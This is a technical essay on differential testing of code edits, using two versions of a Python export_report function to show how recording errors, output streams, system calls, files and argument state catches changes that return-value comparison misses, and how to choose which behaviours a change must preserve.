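# Differential testing of code changes beyond return values: comparing errors, output streams, system calls and final state

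## What comparing return values leaves unchecked

In differential testing, two or more comparable programs run on the same input, and a tester or script compares what they did. The programs can be rival products, such as C compilers from different vendors, or two versions of one program, before and after an edit. Comparing two versions helps maintainers check whether the edit changed something its author meant to leave alone. The behaviour of the version before the edit (the base version) serves as the reference for the version after it (the candidate version).

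A differential testing harness picks an input, runs the base version and then the candidate on it, and records the same things about each run. It then compares the two records. If they differ, it reports the input along with both records; otherwise, it goes on to the next input.

The simplest harness records only the value a function returns. But a function can also raise an error, print a message, write a file or alter its caller's data. Each kind of behaviour that a harness records is a channel, and every channel needs a comparison rule to decide whether two of its records count as the same. Equality works for a row count, but a log line that includes the time of day needs a looser rule.

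### Where the method comes from

The term "differential testing" goes back to McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), an account of several years of compiler testing at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman and his colleagues generated random C programs, often 500 to 600 lines long, and fed them to compilers. Judging the results was harder than generating the programs, because nobody knows in advance what 500 lines of random C should print. Testers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for all test automation.

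McKeeman got around the shortage by giving the same program to several compilers. If one produced a different result, it might have a bug. Machines could run millions of such tests, and people had to look only at the disagreements. Even this first harness compared more than output. It had separate categories for tests where the compiler under test crashed or looped forever, tests where some but not all of the runs ended abnormally, and tests where every run finished but the printed results differed.

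McKeeman also discusses comparing old and new versions of the same product. A company that replaces an old compiler needs the new one to duplicate its behaviour to avoid upsetting existing customers, and a test harness can flag every new result "(correct or not)" that disagrees with the old one. Barr and colleagues would class the old version as a derived oracle, which a tester takes from an existing artefact instead of writing.

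This explains much of the method's appeal in large codebases. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams had adopted the method. One respondent's team could not write ordinary assertions because its data was too broad for anyone to say what the correct answer was. Another relied on the method to check that changing one feature of Search had not affected the hundred or so others.

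A differential test can show that two programs differ, but not which of them is wrong. Most of the bugs that McKeeman's harness exposed turned out to be in the comparison compilers, which served as the reference. When the reference is the base version of the same program, the test reports a difference whether the candidate fixes an old bug or introduces a new one.

Agreement between two versions also covers only the inputs that somebody ran. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, so any practical search for one will be unsound or incomplete. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) gives an example in which two versions differ on a single value. A developer of the web-crawling library Scrapy committed an edit with the message "Simplify retry_times assignment statement". The old code used a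 request's own retry limit whenever the request carried one. The new code used that limit "or" the general default, and since Python treats 0 as false, a request that asked for no retries now got the default number. The two versions agree on every other limit a request can carry, and the developers noticed the difference several days later.

Ordinary regression tests, which compare a program's behaviour with expectations written earlier, offer weak protection against slips like this. Gröninger and colleagues hand-labelled 224 code changes from ten Python projects as preserving or altering behaviour. The projects' existing tests caught 7.6% of the changes that altered it. Some of that failure comes from the tests' inputs and some from what they check. *Automating Differential Testing with Overappoximate Symbolic Execution*, by Rutledge and Orso, lists limited coverage and approximate oracles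 among the usual defects of regression suites. Evans and Savoia generated tests from both the original and the modified version of three systems and ran both sets on both versions. They found 21%, 34% and 21% more behaviour changes than regression testing alone.

### Two versions of export_report

The short Python function `export_report(rows, path)` illustrates how the choice of channels affects a differential test. It writes a report to disk and returns the number of rows it wrote. Each row has an identifier and an amount. The amount is normally an integer or a float, but it is `None` if the source had no figure and text if an earlier step went wrong.

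```python
import os, sys
from operator import itemgetter

def export_report(rows, path):                # base version
    lines = []
    for row in sorted(rows, key=itemgetter("id")):
        amount = row["amount"]
        if amount is None:
            print(f"skipped row {row['id']}", file=sys.stderr)
            continue
        if not isinstance(amount, (int, float)):
            raise ValueError(f"bad amount in row {row['id']}")
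        lines.append(f"{row['id']},{amount:.2f}\n")
    tmp = path + ".tmp"
    with open(tmp, "w", buffering=1) as out:  # one write per line
        for line in lines:
            out.write(line)
    os.rename(tmp, path)
    return len(lines)
```

Someone then asks for a faster version and gets this:

```python
def export_report(rows, path):                # candidate version
    rows.sort(key=itemgetter("id"))                         # (e)
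    lines = ["%s,%.2f\n" % (r["id"], r["amount"])           # (a)
             for r in rows if r["amount"] is not None]      # (b)
    with open(path, "w") as out:                            # (c)
        out.write("".join(lines))             # one write in all
    with open(path + ".idx", "w") as idx:                   # (d)
        idx.write("\n".join(str(r["id"]) for r in rows))
    return len(lines)
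```

Suppose the harness compares return values on three inputs. The first has 1,000 good rows, and both versions return 1,000. The second is missing three of its 1,000 amounts, and both return 997. The third has the text "n/a" where an amount should be, and neither version returns anything. A harness that records only return values treats the two empty records as a match. The candidate passes all three tests and would pass more tests like them, because the count is right whenever it returns one.

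It has nonetheless changed in five ways that somebody could care about.

(a) On the row with "n/a", the base version raises `ValueError` and the candidate raises `TypeError`, which comes from Python's own formatting code. A caller that catches `ValueError` to skip a bad report will now crash. Python's documentation, as amended in Hettinger's *Clarify ValueError's broad applicability*, describes `ValueError` as the error for an argument of the right type with an inappropriate value, and the blog post *Raise the right exceptions* recommends `TypeError` for a non-numeric argument. By that convention the candidate raises the more appropriate exception, but a differential test can establish only that the two versions disagree.

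(b) The base version prints a warning for each skipped row on standard error, the output stream for diagnostics. The candidate skips the same rows but prints no warnings, so anyone watching for them no longer learns that three amounts are missing.

(c) The base version writes to a temporary file and renames it when it is complete. *os.rename documentation slightly inaccurate*, an entry in Python's bug tracker, includes documentation text that describes a successful rename as atomic, as the POSIX standard for operating systems requires. Another program that opens the report therefore gets either the complete old report or the complete new one. The candidate writes directly to the destination, so another program can read a partly written report, and a power failure can leave a fragment in place of the old report. After an undisturbed run, the report contains the same bytes with either version.

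(d) The candidate leaves an index file in the same directory as the report. A nightly job that collects every file in that directory will collect the index file too.

The base version sorts a copy of the rows, while the candidate sorts the caller's own list. This avoids making a copy, but it reorders data that the caller may still be using, perhaps alongside a second list that is still in the original order.

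The candidate also merges 1,000 small writes into one. That is probably where most of the speed comes from, and it harms nobody.

| Difference | Input that brings it out | Return values | Channel that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) `TypeError` in place of `ValueError` | a row whose amount is text | none on either side | raised errors |
| (b) no warnings | a row with no amount | equal | standard error |
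| (c) no temporary file and rename | any | equal | system calls |
| (d) extra index file | any | equal | files |
| (e) caller's list reordered | rows not already in order | equal | arguments |
| 1,000 writes merged into one | a report of 1,000 rows | equal | system calls |

System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open, write or rename a file. The final state is whatever remains after a run: files, environment settings, processes still running, and objects in memory, including arguments.

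The inputs in the second column matter as much as the channels in the last. A harness that recorded all five channels but ran only on complete rows in sorted order would still pass (a), (b) and (e), because those inputs don't trigger the differences. A harness that never checks the disk would miss the index file, however varied its inputs were.

Researchers have recorded more than return values for some time, partly because many functions return nothing. Xie's *Augmenting Automatically Generated Unit-Test Suites with Regression Oracle Checking* gives the example of a stack whose `push` operation has no return value. The operation only changes the stack, so Xie treats the object's state at exit as an output and generates assertions about it. Rutledge and Orso compare termination, return values, global variables, output streams and output parameters. Gröninger and colleagues look at return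 values, console output, the functions called and the exceptions raised. *Testora* (2025), which looks for regressions in proposed code changes, compares everything a test writes to the console and the stack trace of any exception.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), the most recent of these tools, uses a narrower definition. It counts a behavioural difference when the two versions raise different types of error, when only one raises an error, or when neither does and their outputs differ. That is enough to catch change (a). But output counts only when both runs finish without an error, so a dropped warning goes unreported if both versions later stop with the same type of error. None of these definitions explicitly includes files left on disk, and a harness built to any of them could well pass change (d).

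Recording more eventually stops being useful. *Mokav* (2024), a test generator built on language models, distinguishes functional differences, which an external observer can identify, from execution differences, which are visible only to someone monitoring the program's internal variables. Almost any rewrite for speed produces execution differences, so a harness that reported them all would reject nearly everything. System calls are close to the line between the two kinds. The operating system can observe them, but many, like the 1,000 small writes, are incidental to the program's purpose.

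### False alarms, misses and flaky results

The merged writes and the index file should get opposite verdicts, so a harness needs a statement of which behaviours count. Binding behaviour is behaviour the candidate must preserve to pass. Which of the five changes affect binding behaviour depends on who relies on the function and for what. A harness can then make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported difference, such as the merged writes, where no binding behaviour changed. A miss is an unreported change in binding behaviour. If the index file matters, the return-value check above misses it on every input.

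The two errors pull against each other, and a little notation shows why. Write *r*(*v*, *i*, *c*) for what version *v* does on input *i* in channel *c*. The candidate passes if, for every input in the test set and every channel in the harness,

*r*(base, *i*, *c*) ≈ *r*(candidate, *i*, *c*),

where ≈ stands for that channel's comparison rule. A return-value check is the case with a single channel. Each added channel or input adds another condition, so a harness that grows can only report more candidates, never fewer. Growth removes misses and creates openings for false alarms. A looser comparison rule works the other way.

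Barr and colleagues describe the same trade-off by comparing a test oracle with an ideal one that is always right. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. For a harness, each miss is a failure of soundness and each false alarm is a failure of completeness. They add that a test oracle cannot in general be both.

Some reported differences have nothing to do with the edit. A flaky result varies between runs of the same code on the same input, for example because of timing, random numbers or a remote service whose responses change. If the warnings in `export_report` included the time of day, two runs of the base version would already differ. Hu and colleagues deal with this partly by normalisation, which removes or rewrites incidental details such as timestamps before comparing, and partly by rerunning every test on both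 versions and discarding any whose result changes.

About 50 of the engineers Gulzar and colleagues surveyed complained of flakiness. One team had compared a program with itself, so that any reported difference would be a false alarm, and the harness reported a significant regression.

An engineer who reads each report can ignore that. Several of the Google respondents said their differential tests could not give a clear pass or fail, and that a person always had to evaluate the result. A grading gate, an automatic check that a change must pass before it earns a score, a reward or a merge, has no such person. One use for a gate could be to judge AI systems asked to make code faster, smaller or cleaner. There, a false alarm rejects sound work, a miss lets `export_report` through with its index file and its silent gaps, and a flaky result makes the verdict depend on which run counted.

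## Deciding which behaviours a change must preserve

A grading gate needs a list, drawn up in advance, of the behaviours a change must preserve. Whether the two versions of `export_report` are equivalent has no definite answer until somebody decides how to treat the error type, the warnings, the rename, the index file, the caller's list and the merged writes.

### Equivalence under a choice of inputs, channels and rules

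Whether two versions are equivalent depends on three choices: the set of inputs *I*, the set of channels *C*, and the comparison rule for each channel. The versions are equivalent if their recorded behaviour meets the earlier pass condition, *r*(base, *i*, *c*) ≈ *r*(candidate, *i*, *c*), for every *i* in *I* and every *c* in *C*. *I* contains every input the function has to handle, usually far more than a harness can run. A pass on a sample of these inputs is evidence only of the behaviour tested, as the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes for refactoring.

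In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) base their tool, FEAGENT, on a definition of this kind. They add assumptions about the environment and a policy on timeouts, and count the relevant starting state as part of the input. A difference on an input outside the declared set does not automatically count against a candidate.

One of their examples shows that whether two programs are equivalent can depend on the inputs. Two Python programs add up the first *n* decimal digits of a quotient. One does long division, and the other converts the floating-point quotient to text and reads off the digits. A benchmark had labelled the pair equivalent. For 10 divided by 3, they agree up to 15 digits, but at 16 the long division gives 48 and the other program gives 50, because the floating-point quotient ends in a 5 instead of a 3.

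The two versions of `export_report` also differ when an amount is a `Decimal`, Python's type for exact decimal numbers. The base version raises `ValueError`, while the candidate formats the number and continues. The function's description allows only integers, floats, text and `None`, so this difference doesn't count if the comparison is limited to inputs the description allows, but it would matter if a caller started passing `Decimal` amounts.

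The choice of channels alone can reverse a verdict. Nelson (2007), in *Requirements on a conforming implementation*, pointed out that the C++ standard described a program's required output both as the data written by the time the program ends and as calls to input and output functions. Some compilers replace a simple `printf` call with an `fputs` call that prints the same text. Nelson noted that this was valid under the first description but invalid under the second.

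In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) judge refactorings from the viewpoint of client code, meaning other code that calls the program. Behaviour is preserved if the same client code, run unchanged against both versions, gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state from the public methods that both versions share. A version that no longer compiles fails outright. In one of their Java examples, an editor's automatic refactoring moved `x[0]` out of a branch that never ran and into the arguments of a new method. Java evaluates arguments before it makes the call, and the array was empty, so a program that used to print "ok" now stopped with an error, although the method returned nothing in either version.

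*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a wider set of channels that includes timing and synchronisation. Including them makes sense for code in which threads wait on one another, but a requirement to preserve timing, taken literally, would rule out every speed-up.

### Four treatments of a channel

A comparison rule can treat a channel in one of four ways. The strictest is an exact match, which requires the two records to be identical. This suits the row count that `export_report` returns and the contents of the report.

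Often only part of a record matters, and a match after normalisation compares just that part. By default, FEAGENT compares the exception type exactly, and each task specifies how much of the message to compare. A change no longer has to preserve anything that normalisation removes, so a careless rule that strips every number from a warning to remove timestamps also leaves the row identifiers unchecked.

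Numeric tolerances need care because small differences add up. Suppose the rule allows amounts to differ by 0.01, and an agent makes ten successive edits that each add 0.009 to the same amount. Each version matches the one before it within the tolerance, but the last differs from the original by 0.09. Comparing every candidate with the original version avoids this drift.

A one-directional rule lets the candidate do less than the base version but nothing new. If *r* is a set of files left behind or of network addresses contacted, the rule is

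*r*(candidate, *i*, *c*) ⊆ *r*(base, *i*, *c*).

A rule that lets the candidate do less than the base version is not strictly an equivalence, because swapping the two versions can change the verdict. It suits side effects that use resources and that nobody asked for. For example, the base version of `export_report` leaves its temporary file behind if writing fails halfway, and a candidate that deleted the file would be an improvement. The same rule would be a mistake for the warnings, because a candidate that printed none of them would pass.

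The last option is to report a difference without failing the candidate. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) applies this approach to side effects when a tool moves statements between methods. Swapping two calls that append to the same list changes the list, but a refactoring does not always have to preserve side effects and their order exactly, so the tool lets the developer decide whether the change is acceptable. Kachroo and colleagues distinguish a candidate that loses required behaviour, a possible regression, from one that adds behaviour, which they call an extension. They say that whether an extension is welcome depends on the task's requirements.

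In a grading gate, this fourth treatment amounts to permission, though the record is still useful to someone auditing the gate later.

### What makes a behaviour binding

Documentation is the obvious place to start, but it seldom covers every behaviour that matters. The description of `export_report` mentions the report and the row count but not the warnings, the rename or the caller's list. It would be rash to assume that a change may therefore alter them.

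*PEP 387* (Peterson, 2009) is Python's current policy on backward compatibility in the language and its standard library. It treats a function's return value, side effects and raised exceptions for a given set of arguments as part of the public interface. It also includes exceptions that programmers commonly catch because their style is to try an operation and handle any failure. Names that begin with an underscore are private, as is anything the documentation labels private, but a lack of documentation does not automatically make something private.

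A project that adopted this list would treat the `TypeError`, the index file and the reordered list as breaking changes. The missing warnings would probably count too, since printing is a side effect. The policy is less helpful for the merged writes because it doesn't define whether several writes count as one side effect or several.

Existing tests are some evidence of which behaviours matter, because somebody thought those behaviours worth checking, but they can check too little or too much. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) cites evidence that client programs' tests are often too weak to detect behavioural changes in the libraries they use. Kachroo and colleagues used FEAGENT to examine 331 patches by an AI agent that had passed every test in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It flagged 109 as behaving differently from the human reference patch,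 and running the code confirmed 94, or 28.4% of the 331. Nobody ran the same check on the unflagged patches, so the true share could be higher. These differences show that the tests allowed more than one behaviour, but they don't prove that the patches are wrong. A test can also enforce a detail that its author never meant to promise, such as the order in which a collection happens to list its items.

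Existing callers are better evidence when a maintainer can see them. A search of a company's own codebase can show whether anyone catches `ValueError` from `export_report`, or uses the list of rows afterwards. For a public library the search is always incomplete, and a small change can affect many callers. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study in which changed default arguments in the machine-learning library scikit-learn affected 35% of the client programs examined. Changes of behaviour can easily break a caller that still compiles. The paper also cites a finding that they made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked in npm, the package registry for JavaScript.

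### The as-if rule

An optimising compiler also needs a general rule for which behaviours to preserve, because it rewrites programs without knowing who will use them. In C++ this is the as-if rule. According to *General principles*, a chapter of the standard's current working draft, a compiler may disregard any requirement of the standard as long as no one can tell from the program's observable behaviour that it did so.

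The list of observable behaviour has three items: accesses to volatile objects, which are values that something outside the program may read or change; data delivered to the host environment to be written into files; and interaction with devices, where a prompt must appear before the program waits for an answer. The 1999 C standard has a similar list in its section *Program execution*, but its file requirement applies when the program ends. The contents must then be identical to what the unoptimised program would have written.

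Neither list includes running time, memory use or the number of write operations, so an optimiser may change them. This standard therefore allows the merged writes in `export_report`.

The rest of the list transfers less well. It applies to whole programs, so it doesn't count an exception that one function raises and another catches, but a harness that tests a single function has to treat that exception as output. A harness that followed the C rule for files would check the report only after the program ended, so it couldn't distinguish the direct write from the rename, because both leave the same bytes.

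Where the C++ standard allows more than one behaviour, such as evaluating a function's arguments in different orders, the compiled program need only match one of the possible executions. A single run of the base version may therefore record just one of several acceptable results. Once a program performs an operation with undefined behaviour, such as modifying a constant object, the standard places no limits on what the program does afterwards. An input that triggers undefined behaviour in the base version therefore can't supply a reference and belongs outside *I*.

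### Hyrum's law and the case for freedom

The as-if rule assumes that people rely only on what the standard guarantees. But Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including those its contract doesn't guarantee. The software engineer Hyrum Wright, after whom the law is named, discusses it in SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024).

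The best argument for treating all observable behaviour as binding is that the damage from a change depends on what users do, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce it. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes a case at Google involving GoodFastHash, a faster way of computing hashes, the short codes that programs use to organise and look up data. Its developers meant to change the algorithm from time to time and said so in a comment, but code came to depend on the existing behaviour anyway. Some tests relied on the order in which a hash table listed its contents, and some production systems used the hashes as stable keys for cached data. Changing the algorithm would have caused an outage in those systems, however clearly the comment had warned the people running them.

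Even a bug fix can break programs that depend on the bug, according to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research.

The same case can also support the freedom to change behaviour. According to Abseil, accumulated dependence held back improvements to the speed and quality of GoodFastHash, so the habits of a few users affected everyone. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers complains more generally that users can force unwanted backward compatibility on maintainers. Using Hyrum's law as a pass rule would also defeat the purpose of the work, since running time is observable and somebody may well depend on it.

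Implementers can sometimes act early to keep their freedom to change a behaviour later. In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, eaftan recommends randomising the order in which a hash table lists its contents, so that nobody can rely on it. The alternative is to specify the order, if leaving it open brings no benefit. Either way, the code behaves as documented.

I would give more weight to the number of users than either side usually does. The law is about interfaces with many users, so it doesn't cover a helper function with three callers in the same repository. Even popular libraries have functions that few clients use. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) looked at 3,061 client programs of 21 C libraries and found that, for most of the libraries, average client usage was below 40%. That is a reason to check who calls a function before deciding to preserve all of its behaviour. The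 finding is less useful for a function that people do call, because you can't tell from a count of calls whether anyone reads the warnings.

This leaves the behaviours that nobody thought to list. When Python's developers debated a draft of their policy, glyph (2009), in *draft pep*, wanted a clearly labelled "mine-field" of things that applications must not depend on. Another developer preferred to list what was frozen, because people would forget to put important things in the minefield and regret it when they needed to change them. glyph called this a false dichotomy. A harness needs a default for unlisted behaviours, because it has to handle every difference it records. For a public function with unknown callers, the safer default is to treat a recorded behaviour as binding until someone exempts it by name. For a private function whose callers are all known, it is reasonable to start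 from the behaviours those callers use.

### How the task changes the choice

The behaviours a function must preserve can differ from task to task. A change meant only to make code faster must preserve everything a caller can see, but it can alter the internals. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for AI coding agents, calls the behaviour that must be preserved the "observable contract". Its functional check compares return values, exceptions, output streams and exit codes, and a candidate has to pass every test. In one task, an agent made a network-address package faster but failed the check because it broke some obscure rules about subnet masks, even though it passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions.

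In their benchmark, the contract depends on the size of the unit. For a module, function signatures are fixed but the algorithms inside can change. For a package, the public interface is fixed. For a whole repository, only the command-line interface, the output streams and the files it produces are fixed. By this standard, reordering the caller's list is a visible change if the task is to speed up `export_report` alone. If the task is to speed up a command-line tool that contains the function, the reordering matters only if it alters something the tool prints or writes.

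Refactoring is meant to improve the structure of code, so it isn't expected to make the code faster, but it can easily make it slower. In 208 of the 1,080 runs that Wang and colleagues scored, the agent's code passed the functional check but was slower than the original, in one case about thirty times slower. A limit on how much slower the new version may run, with some margin for noise, would catch the worst of these. Refactoring also adds and removes functions, so Gheyi and colleagues compare only the methods that both versions share. That rule is dangerous if the agent's goal is smaller code, because the comparison would miss any public function the agent deleted.

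A bug fix has to change some behaviour. Stellar, a blockchain platform, advises developers in its testing guide to check that all observable outcomes stay the same except for the changes they expect. Those exceptions should be narrow. Suppose the maintainers decide that `export_report` should raise `TypeError` for a text amount after all. They would declare the inputs (rows with a text amount), the channel (raised errors) and the new result. On those inputs the candidate must now raise `TypeError`, and if it still behaves like the base version, the bug is not fixed. The other channels must match the base version even on those inputs. Some tools instead try to infer the expected change from the author's description.

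Policy may also require notice of a change. Peterson's rules for Python exempt reasonable bug fixes, but other incompatible changes normally begin with a warning and a deprecation period of at least two years. The warning is a new behaviour, so it has to be declared too.

Translation to another language makes exact matching impossible for some channels. Go, for example, has no `ValueError`, and its functions usually return an error as a value. Kachroo and colleagues handle such gaps with fixed adapters, which turn one logical call into the form that each program expects. Errors need a similar mapping before they are compared. A mapping that turned every Python exception into a generic "error" would hide the difference between `ValueError` and `TypeError`, which a caller may rely on. Agents also fail to preserve behaviour most often when translating code. In FrontierRefactor, 86.5% of attempts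 to optimise code in its original language passed the functional check, compared with 65.0% of module rewrites and 32.6% of package rewrites in another language.

### A worked table for export_report

Suppose that `export_report` is a public function in a shared package, that some of its callers are unknown, and that the project has adopted Python's compatibility policy. Other programs may open the report at any time, and a nightly job collects every file in the directory. The task is a pure speed-up. One reasonable set of decisions would be:

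| Behaviour | Treatment | Reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count returned | exact match | the function's description promises it | a declared change to what the count includes |
| Contents of the finished report | exact match | other programs read the file | proof that every reader ignores layout, which would allow normalisation |
| Error type for a text amount | exact match | the policy covers raised exceptions, and callers may catch `ValueError` | a declared fix that introduces `TypeError` |
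| Wording of the error message | report without failing | nobody promised it | a caller that extracts the row number from it |
| Warnings about skipped rows | match after normalisation: keep the row identifiers, drop the wording | people use them to find missing amounts | a script that parses the whole line, which would require an exact match |
| Replacement of the old report in one step | match after normalisation: keep the rename to the final path, drop the temporary file's name | a reader may open the report during a run | no readers until the program ends, and an easy way to regenerate a damaged report |
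| Files left in the directory | one-directional | the nightly job would collect anything new | a request for an index, or a job that selects files by name |
| Order of the caller's list | exact match | a caller may use the list afterwards | a private function whose callers all discard the list |
| Number and size of writes | report without failing | the same data reaches the file, and merging writes saves time | a program that follows the temporary file as it grows |
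| Running time | report without failing | a separate speed test scores it | a refactoring task, which would need an upper limit |

The candidate fails on five of these rows. A revised version that kept only one of its changes, the merged writes, would pass. If the function belonged to a script that one person runs by hand and then deletes, only the first two rows might be binding, in which case the unrevised candidate would pass on clean data.

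Such a table is worth checking against the known ways that agents' code goes wrong. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) sorts behavioural differences between agent and human code under five labels, including error handling, the shape of the return value, external effects and silent fallbacks, where code substitutes a default value for bad data without reporting it. A version of `export_report` that wrote 0.00 instead of "n/a" would be a silent fallback. The table catches it through the missing error, provided that the test inputs include a bad amount.

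### Fixing the table before any candidate runs

Kachroo and colleagues require the specification to be independent of the assessment, so that nobody can change it after seeing a disagreement. Reviewers would be tempted to do so, because every change in the candidate is defensible: `TypeError` is arguably the better exception, fewer warnings make a quieter log, writing directly to the destination is simpler, an index could be useful, and sorting in place saves memory. A reviewer who heard these arguments one at a time, and wanted the candidate's large speed-up, might accept them all.

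Revising the table after seeing results also tends to remove false alarms but not misses. When the harness reports a difference, someone asks whether the rule is too strict, but a channel that the harness doesn't record never produces a difference, so nobody asks whether to add it. And if the rules change between candidates, their scores no longer measure the same thing.

Much of the table can be fine-tuned using the base version alone. Before testing any agent, Wang and colleagues ran the proposed test suites five times and dropped 31 tasks whose outputs varied. If a candidate later exposes a real mistake in the table, the owner can correct it and rerun every earlier candidate against the corrected table.

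The agent can see the table without seeing the tests. In FrontierRefactor, agents receive the code and the contract but can't see the test inputs or the timing workloads. An agent working on `export_report` would know that it must preserve the warnings, but not which test rows have missing amounts.

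## Running both versions on the same inputs from the same starting state

Once the table is fixed, the harness applies it to two records, one from each version. A difference between the records counts against the candidate only if the edit caused it, so everything else about the two runs should match, including the machine, the installed libraries, the files on disk and the input.

### The paired run

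The harness builds both versions once, then repeats the remaining steps for every input.

1. Build the base version and the candidate from the same image, a packaged file system that contains the operating system, the language runtime and the libraries.
2. Restore a saved starting state: files, environment variables and any database the program uses.
3. Start a new process for the base version, give it its own copy of the input, and run it.
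4. Record every channel in the table, including the files and arguments as the run left them.
5. Restore the starting state again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the candidate.
6. Compare the two records.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) introduced Testora, which follows much of this procedure for pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Testora builds the versions from before and after the pull request in separate Docker containers and runs the same tests in each. Containers also let both versions sit at the same path, so an error message that includes the path doesn't differ for that reason alone. If the edit upgrades a library, the upgrade is part of the candidate, and the two images should differ only in that library.

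A harness can miss a difference if it doesn't restore the starting state before each run. Suppose it lists the output directory after each run of `export_report` but never cleans the directory. On the first input, only the candidate's listing contains the index file, so the harness reports a difference. On the second input, that index file is already there when the base version runs, so both listings contain it and the harness misses the difference. A candidate that returned the right row count without writing anything could also pass, because the base version's report would still be on disk.

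Running each version in its own process prevents the harness from comparing the base version with itself. Python keeps a table of the modules it has loaded, and a second import under the same name returns the first copy. If a harness imports the base version and then the candidate under the same name in one process, it gets the base version both times, and every candidate passes. Separate processes also start each version with fresh global variables and keep a crash in one from stopping the other.

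### Giving each run its own copy of the input

If both runs share one list, the harness can report a difference between identical functions:

```python
def next_id(rows):                # the same in both versions
    return rows.pop(0)["id"]

rows = [{"id": 2, "amount": 5.0}, {"id": 1, "amount": 3.0}]
next_id(rows)                     # base run returns 2
next_id(rows)                     # candidate run returns 1
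```

The base run removes the first row, so the candidate starts from a shorter list. Sharing can also hide a real difference, such as the reordering in `export_report`:

```python
rows = [{"id": 2, "amount": 5.0}, {"id": 1, "amount": 3.0}]
base.export_report(rows, path)
after_base = rows
candidate.export_report(rows, path)
after_candidate = rows
after_base == after_candidate     # True
```

The base version leaves the rows in the order 2, 1 and the candidate changes it to 1, 2. But `after_base` and `after_candidate` are two names for the same list, so they always match. Self-comparison would expose the first mistake, because two runs of the base version would give different results, but not the second, which never produces a difference.

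Each run needs its own deep copy of the input, which duplicates the rows as well as the list that holds them. With a shallow copy such as `list(rows)`, a version that rounded an amount in place would alter the other version's input.

Copying the input for each version is not enough when the input is an object whose methods also changed. CrossHair is a Python tool that searches for inputs on which two functions differ. A discussion on its GitHub page describes a function that calls a method on its argument. The method adds 2 to a number in the first version and 4 in the second. CrossHair built one object and passed it to both functions, so the same method ran both times. After two attempts, it printed that the functions were "likely the same". When the user compared the two methods directly, CrossHair found the difference at once.

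One option raised in the discussion is to build an equivalent object for the other version, but "equivalent" is hard to define if the edit changed the class's data. Storing the code that builds the input, instead of the finished object, avoids part of this problem. Each process then runs that code with its own version of the class. If the code works with only one version, the edit has changed how callers create the object, and the harness should report that.

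### Where the inputs come from

Existing tests are the easiest source of inputs, because someone has already worked out how to set up valid ones. But few may have been written with the edit in mind. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) cites an analysis of 160 popular GitHub repositories in which, on average, 63% of merged pull requests that changed production code didn't touch a test file.

Having more tests doesn't necessarily catch more behavior changes. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six language models simplify or speed up 364 Python programs and functions. They ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. Of these 933 faulty rewrites, 202 passed the benchmarks' own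 tests. The tests in the benchmark with about 21 per problem missed a slightly larger share than those in the benchmark with three. Newer models outperform the six in the study, so the failure rates may be out of date, but the benchmarks' tests haven't become stronger.

Recorded production data shows what callers send, though it may contain few unusual cases. *NEZHA*, by Petsios, Tang and colleagues, describes a tool that compared six libraries that check the certificates websites use to identify themselves, starting from 205,853 certificate chains collected from the Web. None of the sampled certificates made the libraries disagree. All 764 distinct disagreements came from inputs the tool made by altering those certificates. This suggests altering recorded data to generate new inputs, as well as replaying it. Replaying a recorded call also requires the files or database contents it originally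 ran against.

A fuzzer generates or alters inputs at random and keeps some of them to build on. Many fuzzers keep an input if it reaches new code, whereas NEZHA keeps one if it produces a new combination of behaviour across the programs. In an example from Petsios and colleagues, one function accepts even version numbers from 1 to 7 and another accepts even numbers from 3 to 7. After inputs 7 and 0, the input 1 reaches no new code in either function, so a fuzzer guided by coverage discards it. But the first function rejects 1 for being odd and the second rejects it for being too small, which is a new combination. NEZHA therefore keeps the 1 and adds one to it, producing 2, which the first function accepts and the second rejects.

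Random bytes rarely make a valid list of rows. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model write a generator to turn the fuzzer's bytes into valid inputs. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends it back for repair if the base version fails on any resulting input. In the paper's evaluation, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the base program fail. For `export_report`, whose base version raises `ValueError` on a text amount, the repair step would steer the generator away from the rows that reveal the changed error type. A harness that compares errors therefore needs some inputs on which the base version is supposed to fail.

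Symbolic search derives inputs from the code. According to CrossHair's *The Details*, the tool uses a solver, a kind of theorem prover, to explore paths through both functions and look for arguments that make them behave differently. One example compares two functions that delete the element at position *i* of a list. On the list [9, 0] with *i* = −1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0]. Neither function returns anything, so the difference appears only in the list passed as an argument.

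The method suits small, deterministic pieces of logic with type annotations. CrossHair actually runs the code and may pass it any argument, which for `export_report` includes any file path. It blocks side effects by default, so a user would have to permit the file writes and run the search in a disposable environment.

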